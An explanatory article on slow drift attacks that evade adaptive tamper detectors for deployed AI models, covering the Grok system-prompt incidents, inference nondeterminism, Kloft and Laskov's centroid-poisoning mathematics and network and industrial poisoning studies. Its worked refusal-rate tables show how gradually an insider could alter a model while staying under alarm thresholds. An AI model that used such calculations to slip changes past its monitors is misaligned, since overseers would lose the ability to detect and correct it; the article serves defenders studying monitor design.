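# Slow drift attacks on tamper detectors and on fingerprints of deployed AI models

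## Deployed models, reference profiles and slow drift

A slow drift attack evades a monitor that learns. The monitor compares a system with a stored record of its normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ by too much. Because systems also change for legitimate reasons, many monitors keep updating that record from recent observations. An attacker who changes the system in small enough steps can then gradually shift the record, until the monitor accepts behaviour that would once have raised an alarm.

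For AI models, the monitor performs tamper detection, which means checking whether anyone has altered a deployed model or system without authorisation. A deployed model is one that answers real requests, usually on a provider's servers. Customers' programs send it prompts through an interface called an API, and customers rarely see more than the text it returns, sometimes with a few numbers attached.

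### What can change, and who can change it

A request to a deployed model passes through several components, all behind one public name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes among these the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every user's message), retrieval components and tools, safety filters, sampling settings, serving software, hardware, and the routing that decides which machine takes a request. Providers can change any of these without changing the name, and they often do, to fix a fault or save money. One common way to save money is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision.

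People with worse motives can get at the same parts. An attack could come from an insider, a bad update or a compromised supply chain, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). An intruder with stolen staff credentials has roughly the same access as an insider. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on threats at the host. A model's owner uploads it to a cloud provider, which may quietly serve a compressed version to cut costs. Or someone may train a backdoor into the model, meaning a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger switches on, while answers to ordinary prompts stay the same. It matters who the suspect is, because an owner who distrusts the host cannot rely on the host's logs.

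Three incidents in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In February, users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to view, and found a new instruction to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin posted that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

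At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered Grok's prompt again, and the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and video games. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) quotes the start of xAI's post, which called the change an unauthorised modification. According to Newsday (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its code review, and promised to publish its prompts and stop employees from editing them without review.

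An update to upstream code, rather than a rogue employee, caused the July incident. The update fed Grok deprecated instructions on the evening of 7 July, and these stayed live for 16 hours, according to the Grok team's thread in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic tropes. Willison (2026) noticed that wording xAI blamed for this appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts, so anyone checking Grok by reading the public prompt would have missed it.

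Each of these incidents changed Grok's behaviour all at once, and users noticed, so none was a slow drift attack. But they show that people inside a company can and do change a live system without approval, and that they can do it without touching the weights. Someone with the same access and more patience could have made the same change gradually.

### Why a file hash settles the matter for some people only

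A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from the contents of a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Someone who holds the deployed files can therefore detect any change by comparing their hashes with those of the approved version. This check has no threshold to tune, and slow drift doesn't evade it, because even the first small change breaks the match.

However, the hash detects changes only to what it covers. According to xAI, the February and May changes were to Grok's prompt, so a hash of the model's weights would still have matched. An operator also has to hash prompts, settings and serving code, and make sure that the files on disk are the ones in use.

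A customer has no model file to hash. The provider may send a label with each answer, but the customer has to trust it, and the label can change often. OpenAI's API has returned a field called system_fingerprint, which its documentation says identifies the configuration behind the response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values from six model names over two months in spring 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. The most stable name, a dated version that customers take to be frozen, returned 37 different values, and another returned 223. No single value made up more than 18.8% of the observations for any name. A customer who treated every new value as a sign of tampering would have raised repeated alarms. Special hardware can sign a statement of what it is running, but this needs the provider's cooperation. Without it, the customer can only examine the model's behaviour.

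### Why answers vary when nothing has changed

An unchanged model can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, partly by design, so a mismatch with a saved answer doesn't show that the model has changed. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the server then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the server always takes the most likely one, which should make the output repeatable.

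A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, by asking a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about Richard Feynman. The runs produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

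The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of the sums, which shifts the probabilities very slightly, enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. He's team wrote routines that keep the order fixed whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The fixed-order version was slower, taking 42 seconds on a separate speed test against 26 for the standard software. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed of the random number generator, a common suggestion, removes only the randomness of the draw, so the effect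 of the batch remains.

The same model, prompt and software can also give different outputs on different types of GPU, the chips that run these models, because the software picks different arithmetic routines for each type. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) covers twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy on one set of contest mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across these combinations, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). A customer whose requests go to different types of GPU will see some of this variation from one request to the next.

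Cooper and colleagues also found that a change in the prompt's text can look like hardware noise. One of their models came with a prompt template that inserts the current date. When a test run spanned two calendar days, the measured divergence between GPUs rose by as much as 37.6%, in cases that would otherwise have shown none. An unauthorised edit to a system prompt could be mistaken for hardware noise in the same way.

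So a monitor cannot require an exact match. It has to treat answers as draws from a distribution, collect a number of them and tolerate some difference. Even the logprobs (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens) vary. Chauvin and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around a stable average. Slow drift attacks stay within the tolerance the monitor allows.

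### Fixed and adapting references

The reference profile, or reference for short, is the stored record of normal behaviour. For a language model, it usually holds a behavioural fingerprint, which is a compact statistical record of how the model answers a set of prompts. (OpenAI's system_fingerprint, despite the name, is a label and records no behaviour.) Some monitors build the reference from ordinary traffic. Others use canary prompts, which are fixed test inputs that the monitor sends to the live system repeatedly. Each canary prompt has a recorded expected answer or distribution of answers.

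An anchor is a reference that stays fixed until an authorised person or process replaces it. An adaptive reference updates itself from recent observations of the live system. For example, suppose an operator sends a model the same set of borderline requests every day and records the share it refuses, which is 90% on the day of approval. An alarm goes off when the day's share differs from the reference by more than 3 percentage points. This example ignores random variation.

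Now the owner ships an authorised update, one the owner has approved and recorded, to reduce needless refusals. The share falls to 84%. With an anchor at 90%, the alarm goes off that day and every day after, until someone replaces the anchor. If nobody does, staff learn to ignore the alarm, and a real attack the following week would only set off the same alarm. If the reference is instead the previous day's share, the alarm goes off once, on the day of the update. The next day, the monitor compares 84% with 84% and raises no alarm.

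An attacker who wants the model to refuse much less might lower the refusal rate by one point a day, again starting from 90%.

| Day | Share refused | Gap from the anchor | Gap from the previous day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 3 | 87% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 4 | 86% | 4 points: alarm | 1 point |
| 30 | 60% | 30 points: alarm | 1 point |

The anchor catches this on the fourth day. The adaptive reference never does, though by the end of the month the model refuses a third less than it used to. Had the attacker made the whole change overnight, both would have caught it. What the adaptive reference gave up is the comparison with the approved model. It tests only whether the system has changed since yesterday. (Real update rules are usually gentler than copying yesterday's value, and how fast an attacker can move them is a matter of some simple mathematics that comes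 later.)

People have practical reasons for choosing adaptive references. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, with no approved copies for comparison and no ground truth about when the endpoints changed. Each hour they compared two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples, roughly one day against the day before. They flagged a change when the gap was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. Of the providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes, two replied. Both declined to give details, but one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. With a threshold that high, 37 is probably an undercount, and a fixed reference would have needed replacing after each change. The method suits its purpose of catching abrupt, undisclosed changes. It is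 less suited to catching a patient attacker, because both the reference and the recent average that sets the alarm level adapt over time.

### Two routes for the attacker

There are two quite different ways to lead an adaptive reference astray, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

On the poisoned-data route, the attacker contributes some of the data that the detector learns from. Suppose a monitor learns what is normal from all customer traffic. The attacker opens accounts and sends requests chosen to widen the range that the monitor treats as normal, so that a later change to the model will fall inside it. The model hasn't changed yet, and the attacker's influence is limited because most of the data still comes from honest customers. If 5 in every 100 observations are hostile, a median will hardly move. The operator can also cap how much any one account contributes.

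On the altered-system route, the attacker changes the monitored system itself, as in the refusal example. Every observation then comes from the altered system, so there is no majority of unaltered observations for a median to recover, and collecting more data only gives a more precise estimate of the altered behavior. If the monitor learns only from canary prompts, which it sends itself, outsiders can't slip data into the reference, which mostly closes the poisoned-data route. But an insider who edits the system prompt still shifts the answer to every canary.

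Attackers who tamper with a deployed model mostly use the altered-system route. Defending against them requires something they cannot reach, such as an anchor in separate storage or a trusted copy (a copy of the approved model kept where the suspected attacker cannot alter it). Even if a detector does well in experiments where the attacker controls only a small fraction of the training data, those results are little evidence of how well it would work in this case.

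### Tamper detection and ownership fingerprinting

The word "fingerprint" is also used in a neighbouring field with nearly the opposite aim. Ownership fingerprinting is used to check whether a suspect model descends from one's own, typically because somebody may have stolen it, whereas tamper detection is used to check whether a particular deployed model has changed at all. Hu and colleagues distinguish verifying a model's lineage from finding unauthorised modifications to one specific deployment.

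Ownership fingerprints and tamper detectors need opposite sensitivities. A thief will fine-tune the stolen model (train it further on new data), prune it or quantise it, so a good ownership fingerprint has to survive all of those changes, while a tamper detector has to catch them. An operator who used an ownership fingerprint to look for tampering could get a clean match from a model with a new backdoor. Logprob tracking is much more sensitive. In tests on small open models, Chauvin and colleagues could use it to detect a single step of fine-tuning. A thief's altered copy would fail that test, and the owner would learn nothing about where it came from.

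Researchers disagree about how sensitive tamper detectors should be. Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic difference in the outputs as worth reporting, including differences caused by new hardware or serving software, because any of them can disrupt a customer's application. Ristea and Mavroudis treat variation in the serving infrastructure as noise that a fingerprint has to tolerate. Hu and colleagues design their test to ignore changes in temperature. The right choice depends on how the person running the monitor plans to respond to an alarm. A researcher who needs reproducible results should use Chauvin and colleagues' standard, while a security team that must investigate every alarm probably can't. Under any of these rules, the test can show only that the outputs have changed, so finding out whether somebody approved the change requires checking the owner's records.

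## How an attacker moves an adaptive reference

Each observation can move an adaptive reference only a limited distance, so it is possible to calculate how fast an attacker can move it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) does this for a very simple detector that security teams have used to spot attacks in network traffic. The paper covers the poisoned-data route, but the same calculation is more worrying on the altered-system route.

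### The best place to put an attack point

The detector turns each observation into a list of numbers, which is a point in space. Its adaptive reference is a centre c, the running mean of the points it has learned from, and its tolerance is a fixed radius r. If a new point lies within r of c, the detector accepts it as normal and updates c with it. Otherwise, it raises an alarm and doesn't learn from the point.

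The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point A, which lies outside the accepted region and would raise an alarm if sent now. The attacker first sends points that the detector accepts, each of which pulls the centre a little towards A, until the region includes A. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the centre and the radius, and can add data but not edit what the detector has stored.

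They measure progress by the relative displacement D, the distance that the centre has moved towards the target, counted in radii:

D = (c − c₀) · a / r

Here c₀ is the starting centre, and a is the unit vector from c₀ to A. The dot product measures only movement in that direction. A target that starts 6 radii from the centre needs D = 5, because the accepted region reaches one radius ahead of its centre.

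Suppose the detector gives each new point x a weight of 1/n. Accepting x then moves the centre by (x − c)/n. The detector accepts x only if x − c is no longer than r, so no single point can move the centre by more than r/n. To get the full r/n in the right direction, the attacker has to put the point at

x = c + r·a

which is on the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target. A point closer in would waste some of the permitted distance, and a point elsewhere on the edge would spend some of it on sideways movement. The gain from the best point is the same wherever the centre happens to be. So the attacker can't do better by planning ahead, and just puts each new point on the new edge.

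### What the detector forgets

How far this gets the attacker depends on how the detector weights old data. Suppose it starts with n clean points and remembers everything. The first attack point gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), the next 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The bound on the right is the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance D. Nelson and Joseph showed this in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof.

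Now suppose the memory has a fixed size, so that a new point always gets a weight of 1/n. (Engineers know this rule as an exponentially weighted moving average.) Every attack point then adds the same 1/n to D, and

D = i/n

This is only linear, and Kloft and Laskov conclude that the detector "cannot be considered secure" if the attacker controls all the data. The two rules compare as follows for n = 1,000:

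| Displacement D | Attack points needed, fixed memory | Attack points needed, full memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | about 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,720 |
| 2 | 2,000 | about 6,390 |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 147,400 |

Full memory helps a lot against a distant target but hardly at all against a near one. The row for 0.18 matters because that is roughly the furthest any attack had to go in their test on real traffic.

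The fixed-memory rule above keeps the memory at n points by, in effect, removing a copy of the current centre each time a point comes in. Removing a random old point instead gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in the journal version of the paper, say that removing the oldest point, as a plain moving window does, can be handled similarly. The displacement does grow linearly, but working through their update formula shows that it grows faster than under the fixed-memory rule, because the oldest point lies well behind the moving centre and dropping it also pushes the centre forward. In the long run the centre moves about 2r/n per point, and for n = 1,000 the attacker reaches D = 5 with about 2,700 points instead of 5,000.

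Another rule removes the stored point closest to the new one, which keeps the stored data varied. Kloft and Laskov simulated this with 100 stored points in 2 to 100 dimensions, sending 500 attack points each time. The attacker still made linear progress, and it was faster in higher dimensions, where this rule did worse than the simple average. Behavioural fingerprints often hold many numbers, so the rule is unlikely to help protect them.

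### When honest data pulls back

So far the attacker has supplied every point. Suppose instead that each point comes from the attacker with probability v, and otherwise from honest traffic whose average stays at c₀. An attack point still pushes D up by 1/n. An honest point, on average, pulls it back by D/n, because the centre is now D radii away from where honest points lie. The expected change per point is therefore

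[v − (1 − v)D] / n

This is positive only while D is below v/(1 − v), so the expected displacement rises towards that value but does not exceed it, however long the attack lasts.

An attacker who supplies 5% of the points can expect to move the centre no more than about 0.053 radii. The size of the memory affects only how quickly the centre moves. With a memory of n = 1,000 points, the centre gets halfway to its limit after about 730 points, of which about 36 are hostile. Kloft and Laskov tested the formula by simulating a detector with a memory of 100,000 points and a 5% attacker, and the displacement closely followed the prediction over 500,000 points.

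To reach a given D, the attacker must supply at least D/(1 + D) of all data, which is two thirds for D = 2 and five sixths for D = 5. This is a better guarantee than full memory, which only slows the attack.

But the proof assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, even after the centre has moved. A real detector would start rejecting the honest points on the side away from the target, which pull the centre back the most. In an extreme case where all honest points lie very close to c₀, the detector rejects all of them once D passes 1. Nothing then pulls the centre back, so an attacker with slightly more than half of the data can move it as far as they like. The two-thirds figure for D = 2 is therefore not a safe bound for a detector that discards the points it rejects.

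### The freeze-and-revert rule

Kloft and Laskov deal with this by watching the false-alarm rate, the share of honest points that the detector rejects. If the rate goes above a limit α, the detector reloads a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. As the attacker drags the region away from honest traffic, false alarms rise and give the attack away. With this rule, and assuming that honest data is spread symmetrically along the attack direction, the expected displacement is at most

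[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

If α is zero, this is the old limit of v/(1 − v). When v is 5%, raising α from zero to 0.5% raises the limit only from 0.053 to 0.058. An α of 10% would raise it to 0.17, so setting α too high removes most of the protection.

Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% a reasonable limit in their setting, where an undisturbed detector rejected 0.1% of honest requests. A lower limit would repeatedly stop the updates unnecessarily, and a higher one would let more of an attack through.

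The rate is hard to measure because the rule counts rejected honest points, and the operator has to know which points are honest. This was easy in the experiments because the researchers had set aside 500 requests they knew were harmless. For live use, they suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and only then learning from it. The held-back data may include attack points, which raise no alarms because the attacker chose them to be accepted. These points make the measured rate lower than the true rate, though the error is small when they make up 5% of the data.

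### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real HTTP requests (messages browsers send to web servers) sent to a research institute in Germany. They also used 69 attack instances from 20 classes, generated with Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all the new data. The detector started with 250 normal requests, with its radius set to reject 0.1% of them, and dropped the nearest old point whenever it added a new one. The researchers took one instance from each class and ran the attack until the detector accepted that instance. All 20 attacks succeeded after overwriting between 0 and 35% of the training points (2 to 35% in the journal version), so even the hardest took fewer than 90 requests.

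Progress was linear, as predicted, but at about half the speed of i/n, probably because the attacker has to send a real request rather than an ideal point. The researchers built their requests by joining pieces of normal requests in roughly the right proportions. An attacker can put these pieces in a part of the request that the web server ignores, so that they don't cause an error.

They then worked out what share of the traffic an attacker would need if the rest were honest. This time they trained the detector on 1,000 requests and measured how far outside the boundary each class of attack lay. The distances ran from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, which gives critical shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov's shorter conference paper, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), rounds this to 5–15%. (The longer versions say 5 to 20% in the text, but nothing in their tables is above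 15.2%.)

Simulated attacks agreed well with these figures. For the most distant exploit, against a Microsoft web server, the predicted share was 15.2%; the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. For the closest exploit, Kloft and Laskov predicted 5.5% in the journal version; the attack succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

The operator of a busy website might reasonably hope that no attacker can supply 15% of its traffic, but 5.5% is harder to rule out. However, the test covers only short distances. Every exploit was already within a fifth of a radius of being accepted, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that need to move a reference by several radii. Full memory would hardly have slowed the attacker over such short distances either.

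### When the attacker has altered the model

Kloft and Laskov didn't consider a monitored system that itself changes, so what follows is an inference from their formulas. Suppose a tamper detector keeps a running average of a deployed model's results on canary prompts. Once somebody alters the model, the attacker's share v is 1. Then v/(1 − v) has no finite value, so the cap disappears and the linear result D = i/n applies. The only remaining limit is the speed limit of r/n per check.

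Suppose an attacker wants to lower the refusal rate from 90% to 60% without setting off the earlier refusal monitor, which raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 points from the reference. The reference is now a running average that gives each new reading a weight of 1/n and excludes readings that raise an alarm. If the attacker keeps the model exactly 3 points below the reference, the reference falls by 3/n points a day. It has to fall by 27 points, to 63%, before a reading of 60% raises no alarm.

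| Memory n, in daily checks | Top speed of the reference | First day at 60% without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points a day | 10 |
| 7 | 0.43 points a day | 64 |
| 30 | 0.1 points a day | 271 |
| 90 | 0.03 points a day | 811 |

With a memory of 90 daily checks, the attack takes over two years, and many attackers would give up or lose their access first. But the memory sets how many checks the attack must last, so checking more often shortens it. If the operator keeps n = 30 and checks every hour, the attacker needs 271 hours, or a little over 11 days. An operator who checks more often should lengthen the memory in proportion. More frequent checks can still be useful, since averaging them reduces noise and may allow a smaller r.

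The freeze-and-revert rule fails if the monitor counts only alarms on live results, because the attacker never crosses the alarm threshold and the count stays at zero. The rule works only if the monitor also tests its reference against results known to be good, either stored from the time of approval or taken from a trusted copy.

Suppose the operator has kept two weeks of readings from the approved model, all between 89% and 91%. With n = 30, the reference drops below 88% after about 20 days, and the monitor starts to reject the stored readings of 91%. It then goes back to its reference of 90% and stops updating it. The live model is at about 85% by then, so the alarm goes off after a change of 5 points instead of 30. This defence depends on the stored readings staying fixed, so the attacker must not be able to access them.

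Kloft and Laskov's attacker can move the centre without limit because the accepted region moves with it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead confines attack points to a fixed region around the true mean. It gives guaranteed limits on the damage from an attacker who watches a running mean and adapts to it, whereas earlier guarantees of this kind covered only attackers who chose all their poisoned data in advance. With a fixed region, the same balance of pushes and pulls moves the reference by at most v radii. Even an attacker who supplies all the data can move the reference only to the edge of the region, which is why limits on total movement are worth having.

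### Keeping up with honest change

The obvious response is to make the memory very long, or to remember everything, but then the reference can no longer follow legitimate change. The same formula can be used to calculate how much of this ability is lost.

Suppose the refusal rate drifts for innocent reasons by g points a day. A running average with a weight of 1/n lags behind it by g × n points. If the lag is greater than r, every reading raises an alarm, so the operator needs r/n to be at least g. But r/n is also the fastest rate at which an attacker can move the reference. A reference that can follow innocent drift of 0.1 points a day will therefore let an attacker move it by 0.1 points a day too. No choice of n prevents this, because the detector has only the readings, and these don't show who caused the change.

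A detector that remembers all past data gives each new point less and less weight, so under steady drift its reference falls further behind until the alarms never stop. Kloft and Laskov say that remembering everything defeats the main purpose of a detector that learns as it goes.

The same problem occurs outside AI. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes greenhouse monitors that have to retrain as the plants grow, which helps an attacker hide slow changes. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a detector for attacks on quantum key distribution (a way of sharing encryption keys), keeps both a moving reference and a fixed one because an attack that builds slowly enough can evade the moving one.

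An adaptive reference can also fail to follow a sudden authorised change. If an update lowers refusals from 90% to 84% overnight, a detector that learns only from accepted readings will reject the new rate every day and never adapt, so somebody has to replace the reference by hand. The operator could let the detector learn from rejected readings as well, and with n = 30 it would then accept the new rate after 21 days of alarms. But it would also accept an unauthorised change of the same size if staff ignored the alarms for those three weeks.

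### If the assumptions don't hold

These speeds are for an attacker who knows the detector, moves in a straight line and faces almost no noise. Real attackers will usually be slower, though in some cases they can be faster.

**Knowledge of the detector.** Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, on the principle that security shouldn't depend on keeping a method secret. They add that anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the centre. Bose and colleagues make a similar choice because attackers can infer a model's hidden parameters from its answers. Suppose an attacker doesn't know r and, to be safe, stays within half of it. In the refusal example with n = 30, reaching 60% then takes 571 days instead of 271. Secrecy slows the attacker, but progress is still linear, and an insider who can see the monitor's settings avoids the delay.

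An attacker who sends data can choose each point fairly freely, within the practical limits seen in the web test. Someone who alters a model has less control over how the canary results change. Editing the system prompt to lower refusals may also change the length or tone of answers, and if the fingerprint measures those, the side effects use up some of the permitted distance. If only half of each step goes in the wanted direction, the attack takes about twice as long. Some changes can't be made gradually, and their first step may be too big to hide. A change that the canaries don't measure uses none of the permitted distance, so the attacker can make it all at once.

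If the readings are noisy, an attacker who aims for the exact edge of the accepted region will cross it about half the time, so they have to leave a margin. For example, a check might use a single measurement with normally distributed noise, with r set so that an unchanged model raises an alarm once in 1,000 checks. An attacker who accepts one alarm in 100 can then keep the model's average about 0.29r away from the reference, which moves the reference by about 0.29r/n per check. A tolerance set this close to the noise thus slows the attack by a factor of more than three. The alarm rate also provides evidence of the attack, because 1,000 checks will now produce about ten alarms instead of one. If the operator sets r much wider than the noise requires, the attacker can use most of the extra room.

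Kloft and Laskov keep the radius r constant, and note that if a detector learned its own radius, an attacker could target that too. The monitor that Chauvin and colleagues ran on commercial APIs does adjust its alarm level to recent variation. An attacker could make a model monitored this way behave more erratically until the alarm level rises, and then take larger steps.

**A steady share of honest data.** This assumption matters only on the poisoned-data route. The cap of v/(1 − v) is calculated for a constant attacker share v, but honest traffic often falls at night, and v rises if the attacker's traffic doesn't fall too. Suppose v rises to 30% for a quiet period of 1,000 observations. With n = 1,000, the expected displacement reaches about 0.22 radii by the end, which would have been enough for every exploit in the web test. An operator who relies on the cap should calculate it for the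 quietest hours or stop the monitor from learning during them.

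## What tests of gradual attacks on detectors have found

The speeds calculated so far are for a running mean with a fixed radius. Most working detectors learn something more complicated. Researchers have been attacking those gradually since at least 2008, mainly in network security and industrial control, and have usually succeeded. One research group found its detector hard to move, but managed to move it about a year later. In all of these experiments, the attacker feeds false data to a detector rather than altering a deployed AI model.

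### Boiling Frog on a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that looks for floods of hostile traffic on an internet backbone. They used data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites. The detector records the volume of traffic on 54 links every five minutes and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on the links moves together so closely that four directions, which make up the "normal subspace", describe normal traffic well. The detector raises an alarm when a measurement lies too far from this subspace.

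An attacker can turn this subspace by adding junk traffic. Suppose a network has only two links, and their traffic always rises and falls by the same amount. Plotted against each other, the measurements lie along a 45-degree line, which PCA treats as normal. A flood on the first link alone moves the measurement off the line by 71% of the flood's size. If the attacker adds irregular bursts to the first link until its variance doubles, the best-fitting line tilts towards that link, to about 32 degrees, and the distance drops to 53% of the flood's size. If the variance triples, it drops to 38%. The attacker needs variance more than volume, so the junk can be a small part of total traffic.

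In the experiments, the attacker could add traffic at one site it controlled, but couldn't delay other people's traffic or falsify the measurements. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. One week of junk that increased traffic on the target's links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later account by several of the same researchers, reports a rise from 3.67% to 28% instead. Giving the detector more than four directions didn't help.

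The Boiling Frog version of the attack starts with a little junk traffic and adds more each week. The detector retrains weekly on the previous week's traffic, excluding everything it flagged. Because it has already learned from slightly poisoned data, it lets a little more junk through each week. Rubinstein and colleagues achieved a 50% chance of evading detection by increasing the volume 5% a week for three weeks. Huang and colleagues compared growth rates from 1% to 15% a week. At 5% and 15%, evasion rose significantly within a few weeks, while the slower schedules took many weeks but were harder to notice.

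*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* found that spreading the attack out required much less traffic and only moderately more time. The detector made this easy because it discarded all data more than a week old.

The same group then built a defence called ANTIDOTE and tested it against three poisoning schemes (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009, *Antidote*). Ordinary PCA looks for the directions with the most variance, and variance squares each deviation, so a few large bursts can dominate it. ANTIDOTE looks instead for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that rare bursts hardly affect. It also uses an alarm threshold that resists outliers. Huang and colleagues report that this substantially reduces the influence of outliers and lets the detector reject poisoned training data. The defence relies on most of the data being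 honest. That assumption was reasonable for a backbone network with one compromised site, but it means the defence can't be used on the altered-system route.

### Frog-boiling of network coordinates

In a second set of experiments, the attacker stretched the range of data that the detector accepts. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) tested this approach on Vivaldi, a system that gives every computer in a network a position in an abstract space. The distance between two computers' positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between them, which helps file-sharing programs find nearby partners. Each computer adjusts its position using the positions its neighbours report and the delays it measures.

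Neighbours can lie about their positions, so earlier researchers had added a filter that accepts a report only if it falls inside an ellipsoid fitted to previously accepted reports. This stops attackers who report random positions. The frog-boiling attacker instead lies consistently, shifting the reported position by a small step each time.

Chan-Tin and colleagues tested a gradual attack on a network of roughly 400 computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide research testbed. They measured the median error in predicted delay as a fraction of the true delay.

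| Attack | Filter | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| None | On | about 0.12 |
| Random positions, 11% attackers | Off | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Small steps, 11% attackers, after 500 minutes | On | 0.25 |
| Small steps, 5% attackers, after 1,000 minutes | On | above 0.5 |

The filtered system did worse under the slow attack than the unfiltered one did under the crude attack. The slow attack took only about four hours to have a visible effect with steps of 1 or 2 milliseconds, and about two hours with steps of 5 or 10. In other runs, attackers making up 6% of the network split it into two groups that appeared far apart.

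Honest neighbours pulled the victims back and kept them from reaching the positions the attackers had chosen. The same balance of pushes and pulls produces Kloft and Laskov's cap, under which an attacker with 5% of the data makes almost no progress. Two differences probably explain why 5% was enough here. Victims pass their wrong positions on to other computers, so honest participants spread the error. The accepted range also changes over time. Chan-Tin and colleagues point out that it has to follow recent history because network conditions vary so much, and an attacker who influences that history can gradually widen the range. They conclude that outlier detection alone cannot secure such a system, which also needs a way to verify what a computer reports.

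### Two studies of a water plant

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) got a much more encouraging result for defenders. They studied a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs abnormal data badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a threshold.

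The data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The attacker falsifies a sensor's readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that a full tank overflows. To prepare for this, the attacker sends readings close to normal and moves them towards the false value as the detector retrains. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including its learned weights and when it retrains.

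Kravchik and Shabtai could get only four of ten recorded attacks past the detector, and only after making them smaller. One of those four needed no poisoning, because its error was already under the threshold. They then blocked three of the four by simply adding two related sensors to the model, and the other by halving the threshold. They attributed this to physical laws that tie the readings together, which make it hard for an attacker to get the detector to accept a false value without causing errors on normal data.

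In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) used the same plant and a similar autoencoder, and assumed an equally well-informed attacker. Their attacks mostly succeeded.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10, from recordings of the plant under attack | 7, simulated on normal recordings |
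| Size of attack | Reduced from the original | Up to the full width of the normal range |
| Sensors and actuators modelled | 2, then 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Successes | 4, then none | 7 with the shortest input sequences, 6 with longer ones |

The last column shows successes for the simpler of two attack methods, which moves the readings in a straight line towards the target. The other method, which uses the detector's gradients, succeeded less often.

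The change in the attack data probably mattered most. A recording of an attack contains the false sensor values but not the true readings, so the 2020 study had to start its poisoning from an estimate of them. For the later study, Kravchik and colleagues tried to reconstruct the true readings, decided that this would distort the results, and instead applied the same manipulations to normal data. This is arguably closer to a real attack, because an attacker at a real plant would know the true readings.

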